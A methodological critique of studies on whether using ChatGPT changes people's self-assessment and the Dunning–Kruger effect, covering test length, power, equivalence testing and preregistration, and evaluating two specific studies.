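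### Enough items and enough people

Luck affects scores less on longer tests. If someone has a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, the standard deviation of their score is 19 percentage points on a six-question test, 11 on a 20-question test and 5 on an 80-question test.

AI makes the problem worse by making people's scores more alike. If the reliabilities in Study 2 were really as low as 0.64 without AI and 0.27 with ChatGPT, a test would need about 45 questions without AI and more than 200 with ChatGPT to reach a reliability of 0.8. The true reliability with ChatGPT is probably higher, but a test that is long enough for people working alone may be too short for people using AI.

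Researchers can use simulation to find out how many people they need. They generate data with an effect of the size they care about, run their planned analysis, and repeat this thousands of times. The study's power is the share of runs in which the analysis finds the effect. Jansen and colleagues chose 4,000 people per test because, at that size, 85% of the simulated grammar studies and 82% of the simulated logic studies favoured the version of their model in which weak performers have less insight. An earlier paper, *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, 2018), had found only weak support for that version.

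Fernandes and colleagues also used simulations and concluded that 250 to 300 people would be enough. But their simulations drew samples from people working without AI and compared the lowest scorers with the highest. They also wanted to know whether the pattern was weaker with ChatGPT, and that difference is harder to detect. By our calculation, a study the size of Study 2 would detect a true difference of 0.30 between the two slopes about 77% of the time, but a difference of 0.15 only about 27% of the time.

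Researchers need an equivalence test to show that AI made no meaningful difference, because a non-significant result doesn't show this. They choose the smallest difference that would matter, such as one point out of 20, and check whether the 90% interval around the result lies entirely between −1 and +1. In Study 2, AI changed the signed error by −0.1 points, with a 90% interval from about −0.7 to +0.6, so the result passes. It would fail with a limit of half a point, so researchers should choose the limit before they see the data.

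Researchers should also choose one main outcome. A study might measure signed error, absolute error, the slope, the AUC and the M-ratio. If AI affects none of these and the five tests are independent, there is a 23% chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level. Preregistration, a public record of the planned analysis, makes it harder to pick a favourable outcome afterward. Researchers can still change the analysis, but readers can see that they did. Jansen and colleagues, for example, preregistered their study in 2019 and added the guessing parameter after a reviewer suggested it. They report this in their paper and explain that the power simulations used the earlier model.

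### Two studies put to the test

We can apply these steps to Study 2 by Fernandes and colleagues and to the experiment with fraction problems by Maier and colleagues.

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| People with ChatGPT overestimate their scores | passes |
| ChatGPT makes people overestimate more | fails |
| People with ChatGPT are worse at telling which of their answers are wrong | fails |
| The Dunning–Kruger effect disappears with ChatGPT | the published data can't settle it |
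| People who rate their technical knowledge of AI highly overestimate more | passes as a correlation |
| Practising with an AI assistant doesn't change how well people predict their later score | the published data can't settle it |
| Feedback on AI use doesn't change how well people predict their later score | the published data can't settle it |

Fernandes and colleagues report estimates and scores separately, which shows that ChatGPT users overestimated their scores by almost four points. Study 2 doesn't support the claim that ChatGPT increased overestimation, and the model's bias was slightly lower with ChatGPT than without it. The average AUC was 0.01 higher with ChatGPT, and we calculate a 90% interval for the difference of about −0.01 to +0.03. By this measure, ChatGPT is unlikely to have caused much of the "diminished metacognitive monitoring" that the researchers describe.

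These conclusions depend on the two groups being comparable. Fernandes and colleagues write that they split the sample in two but don't say whether the split was random. They also excluded far more people from the no-AI group. If the 43 excluded people had scored 4 out of 20 by guessing and estimated 13.6 like the rest of their group, that group's average overestimation would have been 4.9 points instead of 3.9. If they had estimated their scores perfectly, it would have been 3.2. The effect of ChatGPT could therefore be between about −1.1 and +0.6 points, before allowing for chance. The equivalence result holds for people who took their time, but it may not hold for everyone who started the study.

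Whether the Dunning–Kruger effect disappeared is harder to judge. The difference between the two slopes could be due to chance, and the correction for luck allows almost any conclusion about the ChatGPT group. The model gives somewhat stronger evidence. σ was apparently higher with ChatGPT than without in only about 2.5% of the model's simulated values, which just meets the researchers' own threshold. But this result depends on assuming that everyone in a group has the same bias. With the individual answers, researchers could estimate reliability better and fit a model with a separate bias for each person.

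The result about knowledge of AI is one of 36 correlations in a table, and we would expect about two of them to be significant by chance. But it appeared in two separate samples, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It shows only a correlation, because nobody assigned people to learn about AI.

The paper doesn't mention preregistration, and some of its numbers don't match. The test of overestimation in Study 1 has 256 degrees of freedom, which implies 257 participants instead of the 246 in the analysis. The mismatch hardly matters for this test because the overestimation is so large, but a similar error could change a borderline result.

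Maier and colleagues' design is stronger. They randomly assigned people to groups and kept 704 of the 720 they recruited. Participants predicted their unaided scores, so they couldn't predict well just by knowing how accurate the AI was. Maier and colleagues preregistered their main analyses, but they treated self-assessment as an exploratory outcome and chose the sample size to detect a difference in test scores.

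For self-estimates, they report only the signed error, which is the score minus the prediction, so a positive value means that people underestimated their score. The signed error didn't differ significantly between the five groups (p = 0.22). But average scores ranged from about 3.5 to 4.0 out of six, so the signed error could hide changes in the predictions. People who received feedback scored about 0.3 questions higher than those who had only the assistant, which would raise their signed error by about 0.3 questions if both groups made the same predictions.

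A nonsignificant difference also isn't evidence that the groups were equivalent. If signed errors had a standard deviation of two questions, which is plausible on this test, the 95% interval for a difference between two groups would extend about half a question on either side of the result. The same proportion of a 20-question test would be more than one and a half questions.

Six answers are also too few to estimate AUC reliably. Someone who gets four right and two wrong provides only eight pairs of right and wrong answers to compare, and someone who gets all six right provides none. To find out whether practice with AI affects self-assessment, Maier and colleagues could repeat the experiment with a longer test, ask for a prediction before practice as well as after, and report predictions and absolute errors alongside the scores.
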